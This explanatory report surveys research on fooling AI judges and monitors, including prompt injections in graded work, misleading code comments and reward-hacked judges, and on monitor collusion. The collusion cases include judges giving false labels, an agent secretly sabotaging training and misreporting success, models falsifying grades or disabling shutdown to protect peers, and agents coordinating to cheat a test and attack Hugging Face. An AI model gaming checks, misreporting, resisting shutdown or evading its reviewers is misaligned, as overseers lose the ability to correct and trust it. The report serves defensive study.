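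OpenAI has built an AI model that attacks the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to find injections that work on the agent. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the attacker learns from its own successes and failures. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved.

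*GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger effort by OpenAI. The company trained an attacker by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other, and used that attacker to harden GPT-5.6. Robustness improved when OpenAI jointly scaled up the attacker's search for each attack, the computing power for self-play, and the simulated situations used in safety training. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 highly robust to injections and hopes that each generation of attackers will make the next generation of models safer.

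However, some injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in the test that Anthropic commissioned, and a Go-playing defender could not resist a new opponent after nine rounds of similar training. OpenAI's attacker also had less practice with attacks over several turns and with jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, which are the attacks that Hagendorff and colleagues studied. Similar gains against those attacks may require training on them too.

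Training of this kind could work well for monitors. A developer could have a model write thousands of programs that weaken the handling of money, each with the most persuasive comments it can produce, and train the reviewer to reject them all. The reviewer would at least become hard for that attacker to fool. Its performance against other attackers would depend on how closely they resembled that one. The developer would also have a model that is very good at deceiving its reviewers, and would have to keep that model and any record of its successful attacks away from the agents under review.

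### Instructed attackers

Every model that attacked in these studies did so because researchers told it to or rewarded it for succeeding. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave reasoning models only a short order to jailbreak the target, the models didn't appear able to do it. With the full instructions, they mostly used the forms of persuasion the instructions suggested and added little of their own. Panfilov and colleagues had to train their attackers not to refuse.

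These results are therefore evidence of what models can do, but they reveal very little about what models would do without instructions. A misaligned agent would have to decide to manipulate its reviewer and then work out how. Working out how is probably becoming easier, since the agent in *AutoRISE* developed its own strategies from a general goal. A higher success rate in a jailbreak study doesn't help to predict whether a model would decide to manipulate its reviewer.

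The targets also make these results harder to apply to the refund agent. Most were chatbots or agents, and the attacker was usually trying to get something that developers had trained them to refuse, such as detailed instructions for making a weapon. The refund agent only needs the reviewer to approve a program, which the reviewer does many times a day and has no general reason to refuse. That could make the reviewer easier to fool than a chatbot. But a reviewer has a narrow job and its developer can limit what it reads, which could make it harder to fool.

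A few of the competition's coding scenarios were closer to the shop's situation, because the target was reviewing a proposed change to a program and the injection was part of the submission. Across all the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded, a lower rate than in the other settings. But that average includes agents writing code as well as agents reviewing it, and people wrote the attacks, so the shop can't use it to estimate how often a capable agent could get its own program past the reviewer.

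## Whether training against jailbreaks also protects judges and monitors

While a chatbot needs to recognise and decline harmful requests, the shop's reviewer has to judge a text correctly even when its author may want it to reach the wrong verdict.

To train refusals, developers give a model many requests and reward it for declining the harmful ones. The model learns to recognise subjects such as poisons and stolen card numbers, and the usual ways of disguising them. It needn't learn to check whether a program still compares each refund with the price the customer paid. A wrong approval is a one-word answer to an ordinary question, so it also looks nothing like the behaviour this training discourages.

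A chatbot can refuse when in doubt, but a judge has no such safe option. An overcautious reviewer delays honest work, and a judge that gives every answer a failing grade is useless for training another model.

Tests of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet suggest that one model can resist jailbreaks far better than another yet be only slightly harder to fool as a judge. When Hagendorff and colleagues set four reasoning models to jailbreak others, they got full compliance from GPT-4o on 61% of harmful requests and from Claude 4 Sonnet on only 3%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models as judges by giving them responses that contained no answer. GPT-4o marked 14.6% of these as correct and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Two models are a small sample, and no one seems to have run the direct experiment of training a model only on refusals and measuring its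 errors as a judge before and after.

### Orders and claims

The usual advice on prompt injection is to treat a stranger's text as information and never obey it. A judge should follow this advice, but the information can also be false. For example, a comment in the refund program might state that another service already checks every refund. That would be a good reason to approve the program if it were true, but if it is false, approval lets thieves claim any refund they like. Learning to ignore orders doesn't protect the reviewer here, because the comment contains no order. Even if a developer deletes the comments, the reviewer still has to read the function names, which can also mislead.

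*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) makes the same distinction between injected commands and what it calls content attacks, which change a judge's verdict through the material under evaluation. Filters can recognise injected commands by their typical wording, but content attacks have no such wording, so the proposed defence is to compare the verdicts of several judges.

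Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, found in early experiments that modern models mostly resisted plain orders to mark an answer as correct. They then submitted non-answers without any instructions for 600 questions from six datasets. GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of the non-answers, GPT-4o mini 98.2% and the reasoning model o1 99.8%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only 61.8%.

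The judges' instructions partly explain their mistakes. Judges were supposed to accept input that "aligns with the question", and a non-answer on the right topic arguably does. Better instructions would probably have led to fewer mistakes. Still, models that could resist an order had almost no resistance to responses that didn't contain one.

Most of these cases were easy to catch by having the judge mark the same response a second time, against a deliberately false reference answer. A correct answer should fail this second check, so if a response passes both, the judge can't have accepted it for being right. With both checks, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1 sorted more than 96% of responses correctly into right answers, wrong answers and attacks. A code reviewer has no reference answer, but the shop could occasionally ask its reviewer whether a program meets a requirement that it plainly doesn't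 meet. An approval would suggest that something in the submission was swaying the reviewer, or that the reviewer wasn't reading it properly.

### Ranking text by authority

Developers' main general defence against prompt injection is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by the role it is tagged with. Under OpenAI's published rules, system messages rank first, then user messages, and the results of tools such as web searches have no authority.

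The ranking covers which instructions a model should follow, but a judge's main task is deciding which claims to believe. It is also unclear where the text being judged belongs in the ranking. Developers commonly put the instructions, the question and the candidate's answer into one user message, which gives the answer the same rank as the instructions. When a judge compares two answers, it shouldn't trust either one, and developers have no standard way to mark where each begins and ends.

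An obvious remedy is to present the answer being judged as if a tool had returned it, which puts it at the bottom of the instruction hierarchy. Gros and Gleave expected this to help and tested it on seven models in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026). As judges, the models marked school mathematics answers as right or wrong, scored answers from 1 to 10, and chose the better of two answers. For each model, task and prompt layout, three other models each ran six searches for a text that would win a good verdict on any question. Each search allowed seven attempts, and the searching model could see how well each attempt had worked. Gros and Gleave then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

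On the mathematics task, the average share of new questions on which the attack won a "correct" verdict was:

| Judge | Everything in the user message | Answer in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 100% |

Moving the answer to the least trusted role made each of these judges easier to fool on average, though the difference for Gemma is too small to be reliable. Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave compared layouts with and without the tool result 60 times. Attacks were clearly more successful with the tool result in 29 of these comparisons and clearly less successful in one.

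They suspect that a role tag signals both where a text came from and how far to trust it. In training, the results of a search or a calculation are usually true, so a model may learn to believe tool results even while it learns not to obey them. A judge that believes a candidate's description of its own answer will give the wrong verdict without following any order. The result also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a text's role largely by its style.

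In one case, a plain warning in the system message that the answer might be manipulative cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 on the mathematics task from 43% to 2%. When the answer was in a tool result, however, the rate with a warning was still 63%. Across all models and tasks, warnings clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3, so a developer would have to test a warning on the particular judge.

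The form of the verdict mattered more. When the judge had to choose between two answers and the attacker's answer wasn't in a tool result, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model except Qwen3 8B, the weakest. The attackers didn't know whether their text would come first or second, so text that argued for, say, the first answer would have helped the rival half the time. The shop could ask its reviewer to choose between the agent's program and the current one, shown in random order, instead of giving a yes or no.

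Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to the shop. The attacks had to work unchanged on every question, whereas an agent can write comments to suit its own program, which should make its task easier. But most of the judges answered with little or no reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks against GPT-5.4 mini with more reasoning, the success rate for answers in tool results fell from 97% to 27%. They didn't search for new attacks on the reasoning version, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 27% of the time.

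### Injections in graded work

In *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, Lermen and Kvapil (2023) added injections to answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then graded. When GPT-4 rated ten items for humour, a plain instruction to give top marks barely changed its average score, from 2.1 to 2.0 out of 5, but a different injection got full marks on all ten. In a test of 24 deceptive plans, one injection cut the average deception score GPT-4 gave from 2.92 to 1.33, while another raised it to 3.29. These datasets are too small to support precise conclusions. Lermen and Kvapil were most concerned that future models would add such text of their own accord, which at least one model has since done.

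Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the Wharton School later ran much larger tests for *This is an Excellent Paper*, with about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The graders scored each paper from 0 to 10, either as written or with a hidden instruction to give full marks. The instruction was a sentence or a long paragraph, and the researchers placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

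The injections raised scores from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the other two, and its scores rose by more than 10 points when the long instruction came at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. Scores from the older and smaller GPT-4o mini rose by nearly 20 points. Leading models have evidently become good at ignoring crude orders in a document they are grading, and training against injections is a likely reason.

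But the graders almost never reported the injections they found. They mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of the leading models' trials, and Opus 4.5, which resisted best, did so in 0.1%. Resisting silently is enough to protect a grade, but it does much less to prevent further attempts, because an agent that fails to sway its reviewer and sets off no alarm can try again. Wanjura and colleagues advise having another model read the transcripts when the stakes are high. A developer could also require the reviewer to report, in a separate part of every verdict, any text that seems meant to influence it.

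Two months later, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) at Michigan State University reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Important** You should give me full credits!*. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions and attacked five graders in three ways. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score at all, and on average 56.9% of attacks succeeded.

That definition accounts for part of the disagreement, since a small rise counts as much as a large one. When GPT-5 mini's instructions included a warning, one type of attack still raised its scores for 73% of answers, but the average rise was only 12% of the scale. Most of the graders were also smaller models than Wharton's. The results also depended on the kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its score for fewer than 10% of answers under the two attacks that relied on instructions. The third gave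 no instructions but misled the grader about how other answers had been marked. Even with a warning against manipulation, Sonnet 4.6 raised its score for 40% of answers attacked this way.

The Michigan State researchers also tried a guard model, which screens each answer for injections before the grader reads it. This worked better than warnings, but the third attack still succeeded on 15% to 23% of answers, depending on the grader. Those figures assume that someone gives the correct score to every answer the guard catches. The guard was trained on familiar injections and was best at catching attacks that resembled them.

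### Checking malicious code

The study closest to the shop's situation is Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026). Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company, and criminals and other abusers had run programs on its network. In March 2026 it found scripts there with thousands of comments telling AI checkers that the code was safe. To test how well such comments work, its researchers inserted them in varying numbers and languages into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, then had seven unnamed models classify the results over 18,400 calls.

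On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few reassuring comments can cause a checker to miss an attack, but that a large number make the attack easier to detect.

The percentages probably exaggerate both effects, because they depend on file size as well as the number of comments. The same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the files with under 1% comments were probably larger than average. The models would have missed many of them anyway, since they caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said. In one band of similar-sized files, adding comments raised detection by 4.9 points. The clearest evidence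 that comments can deceive models comes from one of the cheaper ones, whose detection rate across the scripts fell from 90% to 67% with only 20 comments.

When there were 1,000 comments or more, some leading models returned garbled text or no verdict in the required format, even though they weren't deceived. If a system blocks only what the checker clearly labels malicious, a script that confuses the checker will get through. The shop should treat a missing verdict as a rejection.

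Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model reads the code, replacing variable names with neutral ones, and asking the model about specific kinds of abuse. For much the same reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its auto-mode reviewer reads. Neither these measures nor resistance to persuasion helps with very large files, where the model overlooks harmful lines because they are hard to find among harmless ones. The shop can at least limit the size of a submission, which an ordinary program can enforce without interpreting the code.

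### Recognising harm

Refusal training should be most useful to a monitor that recognises harmful requests, because a chatbot also has to recognise a harmful request before refusing it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven such monitors on 647 harmful requests, after setting each to flag 1% of harmless ones. On the versions of the requests that the protected chatbot answered most often, the monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the chatbot refused as one it answered.

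Karne found that the chatbot and its monitors both judged harm partly by surface wording. Running two monitors together barely helped at the same overall false positive rate, because they tended to miss the same requests. After retraining on harmful and harmless requests with varied wording, one monitor caught 89% of the requests that the chatbot answered, up from 24%. It also improved on datasets outside its training data. The weakness was therefore quite easy to repair once someone had measured it, but more training of the usual kind might have left it in place.

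Hoang, Le and colleagues (June 2026) argue in *Safety Paradox* that better safety judgment can make a model easier to exploit. They measured how accurately 30 open models recognised harmful material and how often one jailbreak worked on them. The jailbreak tended to work more often on the more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.80.

The least accurate models were mostly old or small, and may have resisted the attack because they couldn't understand it. To test whether better judgment itself makes a model more vulnerable, Hoang and colleagues trained four models to judge better or worse and attacked them again. Better judgment raised the attack's success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points. Worse judgment lowered it by 1 to 3 points in three models and by 57 in the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The direction was the same every time, which supports a causal link, but the size of the effect varied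 so much that it would be hard to predict for a new model.

This is more dangerous for chatbots than for judges, because the jailbreak gets a model to write harmful material, and a monitor that only returns a verdict doesn't need to write any. A developer who uses one model both to talk to customers and to check other models' work has more reason to worry, because training it to be a better judge could make it a less safe chatbot. This is an argument for using separate models.

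### A judge that no one attacked

Zhao and colleagues discovered their non-answers by accident while using reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, received each question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. Partway through, the training collapsed. The model stopped solving problems and instead submitted a few introductory words, usually fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge kept marking as correct.

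At some point the model must have produced a nearly empty response and received a reward for it, and training then made such responses more common. No one had told the model to attack the judge, and it could learn to do so without intending to deceive anyone.

The researchers then tested other judges with ten trivial responses, each just a punctuation mark, a blank or a short opening phrase, on five sets of questions. The table gives the share that each judge accepted:

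| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge with extra negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case matters most for training, because a model needs only one response that reliably earns a reward.

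Among Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion weights combined low error with good judgment, but errors rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so bigger judges were not safer. A likely cause, described in the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), is that judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, and larger models do this more. Such a judge may find that its own solution matches the reference answer and approve a response that contains no solution. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, Qwen2.5 72B's error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero, though on more general questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce errors, and it made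 the 7-billion-weight judge much worse.

#### The repair

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing examples of answers labelled right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples. The added examples included none of the ten trivial responses used in the test, several of which were punctuation marks and so quite unlike a first sentence. The repair therefore generalised beyond the added examples, and it also generalised to question sets from outside the training data.

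Ordinary training as a judge, without any of the added examples, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the examples removed most of the remaining errors, including the dangerous worst cases. The final judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it wasn't avoiding errors by rejecting everything.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) ran a harder test of the repair in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They had several models generate many short responses that a model in training might plausibly produce, and kept those that fooled a judge. In 22 of 24 combinations of general-purpose judge and question set, the judge could be fooled on more than 90% of the questions by at least one of these responses. A typical single response worked on only about 30% of questions. The repaired judge could still be fooled by at least one response on 2% to 10% of questions. When the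 researchers added the same responses to a real but incorrect solution, which is closer to what a trained model would submit, the repaired judge never accepted the solution.

They also hardened their own judges and found that the variety of training examples mattered more than the number. Before training, one judge accepted 30% of non-answers from an unfamiliar collection. It accepted 32% after training on a large pool dominated by a few types of non-answer, but only 10% after training that gave equal weight to nine types.

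In the most realistic test, the researchers trained a small model on math problems with Qwen3 30B as the judge, ten times with the original judge and ten times with a hardened one. In five of the runs with the original judge, training collapsed and the judge wrongly approved responses in large numbers. This never happened with the hardened judge. On a second set of problems, it happened in three runs with the original judge and none with the hardened one. Most of the responses that the original judge wrongly approved were empty. The hardened judge almost never approved empty responses, although its training had concentrated on other kinds of non-answer.

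Li, Wu and Liu argue that tools built to resist jailbreaks wouldn't have detected any of this. Many of those tools look for strings of characters that no ordinary writer would produce, whereas these responses are short and ordinary. The argument is convincing for that kind of filter but weaker for training against jailbreaks in plain language, which they didn't test.

They also found that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail when used for training. General-Verifier had looked like the safest judge, accepting less than 4% of the non-answers in every question set. But when they used it to train a model, training collapsed in all five runs. The model learned to submit unfinished solutions, which the test had not included, and the judge made up the missing answers and approved them. Before relying on a judge for training, a developer should train a model against it in a trial run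 and have people read the highest-scoring responses.

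## Whether a monitor might cooperate with the model it watches

A monitor colludes when it knowingly approves something it should reject, unlike the judges that accepted empty answers by mistake. If the shop's reviewer approves the refund program because it believes a false comment, the agent has fooled it. If the reviewer notices the missing check and approves the program anyway, it is colluding, but the shop receives the same verdict in both cases.

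Robustness training addresses mistakes by teaching the reviewer to see through more tricks. It doesn't address collusion, in which the reviewer recognizes the sabotage but doesn't report it, whether or not the agent used a trick. Ordinary tests might not reveal collusion either, because a reviewer that would cover for one kind of sabotage could still catch everything else and score very well.

Training on honest reports is more directly relevant to the problem. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to collude and found, in *Model Organisms of Collusion*, that correcting one kind of collusion greatly reduced the others but did not eliminate them.

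### Copies that need no messages

Two copies of one model might be able to collude without the prior agreement that people usually need, because they have the same weights and tend to answer the same question the same way.

Suppose the shop uses copies of one model as its agent and its reviewer. Before removing the refund check, the agent could consider whether it would approve the change if it were the reviewer. If it would, it can expect the reviewer to approve too. The reviewer could work out in the same way why the agent made the change. A developer who searched the submission for secret signals would find none, because neither copy needed to send any. The copies may not need to predict each other either. If both object to the same company policy, one can undermine it and the other can independently decline to report the violation.

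This argument is about what is possible and gives no evidence that models do it. It assumes that the copies share an aim that conflicts with their developer's, whereas copies of an honest model would also be honest. It also assumes that the copies keep this aim under different instructions, even though the shop has told the reviewer to look for exactly what the agent is hiding.

### Judges that gave false labels

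The best evidence that a judge will knowingly give a false verdict comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction. In ten, it refused to help with experiments meant to distress AI models, and in the other eight, to work on a system for surveilling citizens. The judges only had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

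In the main condition, the prompt explained that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way. An accurate label would therefore help to remove refusals that the judge might approve of. Another condition left this explanation out. Each judge made 90 judgements per condition, and these are the shares it got wrong:

| Judge | With the explanation | Without it |
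|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% |

A third condition reversed the explanation, telling the judges that training would discourage whatever they labelled compliant. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 17% and Opus 4.8's to 3%. The transcripts were the same in every condition, so misunderstanding alone can't explain the errors. In their written reasoning, some judges acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label because of what the true one would lead to.

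Some judges defended the false label by arguing that a model that refuses on ethical grounds is complying with its developer's deeper wishes. To rule out this argument, Lynch and colleagues specified that a refusal for any reason counts as non-compliance. Mythos Preview then gave a false label in only 7% of cases, but it gave no valid label in 76%, mostly because it refused to. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92% of cases.

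Another version of the test used the original wording but added an option to decline. The Claude judges usually declined, but they still gave false labels in 4% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. These results are the most worrying because the judge could have objected openly without penalty.

Judges from other companies gave far fewer false labels in the main condition, from 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because the researchers had picked transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, and the model that refused was always a Claude model. Other judges might be dishonest about other issues.

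No one had tried to trick these judges, so there was nothing for training against tricks to correct. Such training might even backfire, because a model that has learned to suspect manipulation could also suspect its own developer's instructions. One judge's reasoning described the labelling task itself as an attempt to manipulate its training and said it should resist. No one seems to have tested whether robustness training makes this more likely.

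Many people would sympathise with the refusals, so the judges weren't covering up an obvious wrong. In a more clearly harmful case from the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection during training. Gemini had objected that this would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew its consent, and the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported that the training had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions.

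Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once in 20 runs. Several others often blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team, as Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of the models. Gemini remarked in 12 runs that the situation might be a test.

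Lynch and colleagues worry that an agent could sabotage training it objects to, and that a judge with the same objection could fail to report the sabotage. They observed each failure separately but did not test the two together.

### Protecting a colleague

A judge might also lie to protect the model it is judging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models on tasks in which doing the job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, a model had to grade a company's finances, and the correct grade would lead to the shutdown of an AI agent it had worked with. The models knew about their past dealings with the other agent, but no one told them to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, by falsifying results, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. They did so more often for agents that had been cooperative,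 at rates of up to 99%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and falsified the scores when they didn't.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general pattern in five of the models, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested whether the models were loyal to other AIs in particular by replacing the agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the employee about as much as the agent, so solidarity among AIs is an unlikely explanation. The models may instead be reluctant to give a verdict that harms someone they have worked with.

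The falsifying was often deliberate. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, according to the model used to classify the reasoning. Other models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task instead, so the developer would at least know there was a problem.

### Favouring one's own work

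A judge can also be lenient unintentionally. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could recognise summaries they had written and tended to rate them more highly. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* reports that training a model to better recognise its own text tripled how often it preferred its own wrong answers to other models' correct ones. The post calls this collusion, but a model can do it without knowing that its answer is wrong.

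Later studies found a smaller and less consistent effect. A judge that can't solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer, but it might rate another model's wrong answer just as highly. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* accounted for this, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did, with differences on one set of questions ranging from −38% to +90%. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising text to meet easily verified requirements and found little or no favouritism.

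Some of the bias seems real. One theory is that judges prefer text they find predictable, and their own text is the most predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. On a ratio where 1 means no favouritism, judges scored 1.48 for the most predictable programs but 1.03 for the most predictable answers to health questions. Using a sibling model may not avoid the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle both images and text, found favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen.

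For a monitor, it may matter more whether an action looks like its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as less risky when it appears in the conversation as their own than when a user presents the same action. In an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it. If a monitor blocks every action it rates 7 or higher out of 10, a 20% reduction would lower an 8 to 6.4 and let that action through, but a 10 would drop only to 8 and still be blocked. The bias would therefore matter most in borderline cases. Developers can reduce it by having the monitor judge the agent's action in a new conversation, where the action is presented as someone else's.

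These biases are easier to deal with than collusion because they don't depend on the monitor's goals. A developer can test for bias by changing the apparent author and checking whether the verdict changes. To test for collusion, the developer can keep the text and its author the same and change the verdict's stated consequences, as Lynch and colleagues did. The second test works only if the monitor treats those consequences as real.

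### The July 2026 message board

The OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 cooperated extensively, although none was monitoring another. In their test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

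On July 8, a stuck agent left a request for help on a shared software server, and other agents found it. The exchange grew into a message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted 70,000 messages and files by July 13. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

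The agents mostly coordinated on cheating. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer, probably another model, would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the strings. They spent much of their joint effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so they could have passed just by submitting the strings.

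The agents influenced one another partly by giving orders. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their computing budgets to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. When one of these agents hesitated, another argued that its score was already worthless and that the results would save hundreds of others. The hesitant agent then seems to have gone ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

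The agents sometimes restrained one another too. One asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A few agents recognised the activity as unethical and left. But METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Agents joined the attack mainly to get information about the scorer or access to it, not out of loyalty. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment. The model found that 97 had this motive, while 25 were following another agent's assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not check these classifications carefully.

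These agents were all taking the same test, and most expected to benefit from cheating. A monitor has a different job and may gain nothing if the agent succeeds, so the incident is weak evidence that a monitor would join in. It is better evidence that copies need very little communication to cooperate. METR noticed that agents often immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, including in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

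OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors on the test. When it later ran its automatic reviewer, itself a model, on recordings of the agents, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitoring techniques. Still, these results suggest that a company's monitors don't automatically cover for its agents.

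METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. They couldn't tell from the summaries alone whether the model was colluding or too charitable.

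### A copy, a weaker model or a different one

A developer worried about collusion could use an older, weaker model as the monitor, but it would miss more harmful changes. Suppose a copy of the agent catches 90% of them when honest, and the older model catches 60%. If the copy colludes with probability q, it catches 90% × (1 − q) on average, which is more than the older model catches if q is below one third.

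That sounds favourable to the copy, but q isn't the same for every kind of harm. A copy has little reason to cover up a careless mistake. Deliberate sabotage is different, because if the agent has a hidden aim, its copy probably has it too. In the worst case, where the copy reports every mistake it notices but never reports sabotage, the choice looks like this:

| Monitor | Careless mistakes caught | Deliberate sabotage caught |
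|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 90% | 0% |
| Older model | 60% | 60% |
| Both, with either able to block | 96% | 60% |

The 96% assumes that the two monitors' misses are independent, and using both also means more false alarms. The 60% for sabotage is probably too high, because a saboteur would try to fool the older model, and strong models are usually good at jailbreaking much weaker ones. Even so, adding the older model gives the developer some protection against sabotage, while the copy alone gives none. With either monitor, more context improves an honest monitor's judgment but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to collude.

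An equally capable model from another company would avoid the loss of skill and be less likely to share the agent's particular aims, but the shop may not want a second company's model to read its code. A different model could also be lenient for its own reasons, since models protected human colleagues about as readily as AI ones. The shop can remove some of those reasons by not telling the reviewer about its past work with the agent or what a rejection would mean for the agent.

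## What models have done unprompted, and what it shows about motive

Researchers told, trained or tempted most of the models described so far to misbehave. In 2026 several organisations reported cases in which a model attacked or deceived without being asked to, while working on something else. These cases are the best evidence on whether the shop's coding agent might try to manipulate its reviewer of its own accord.

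### An injection on a judge

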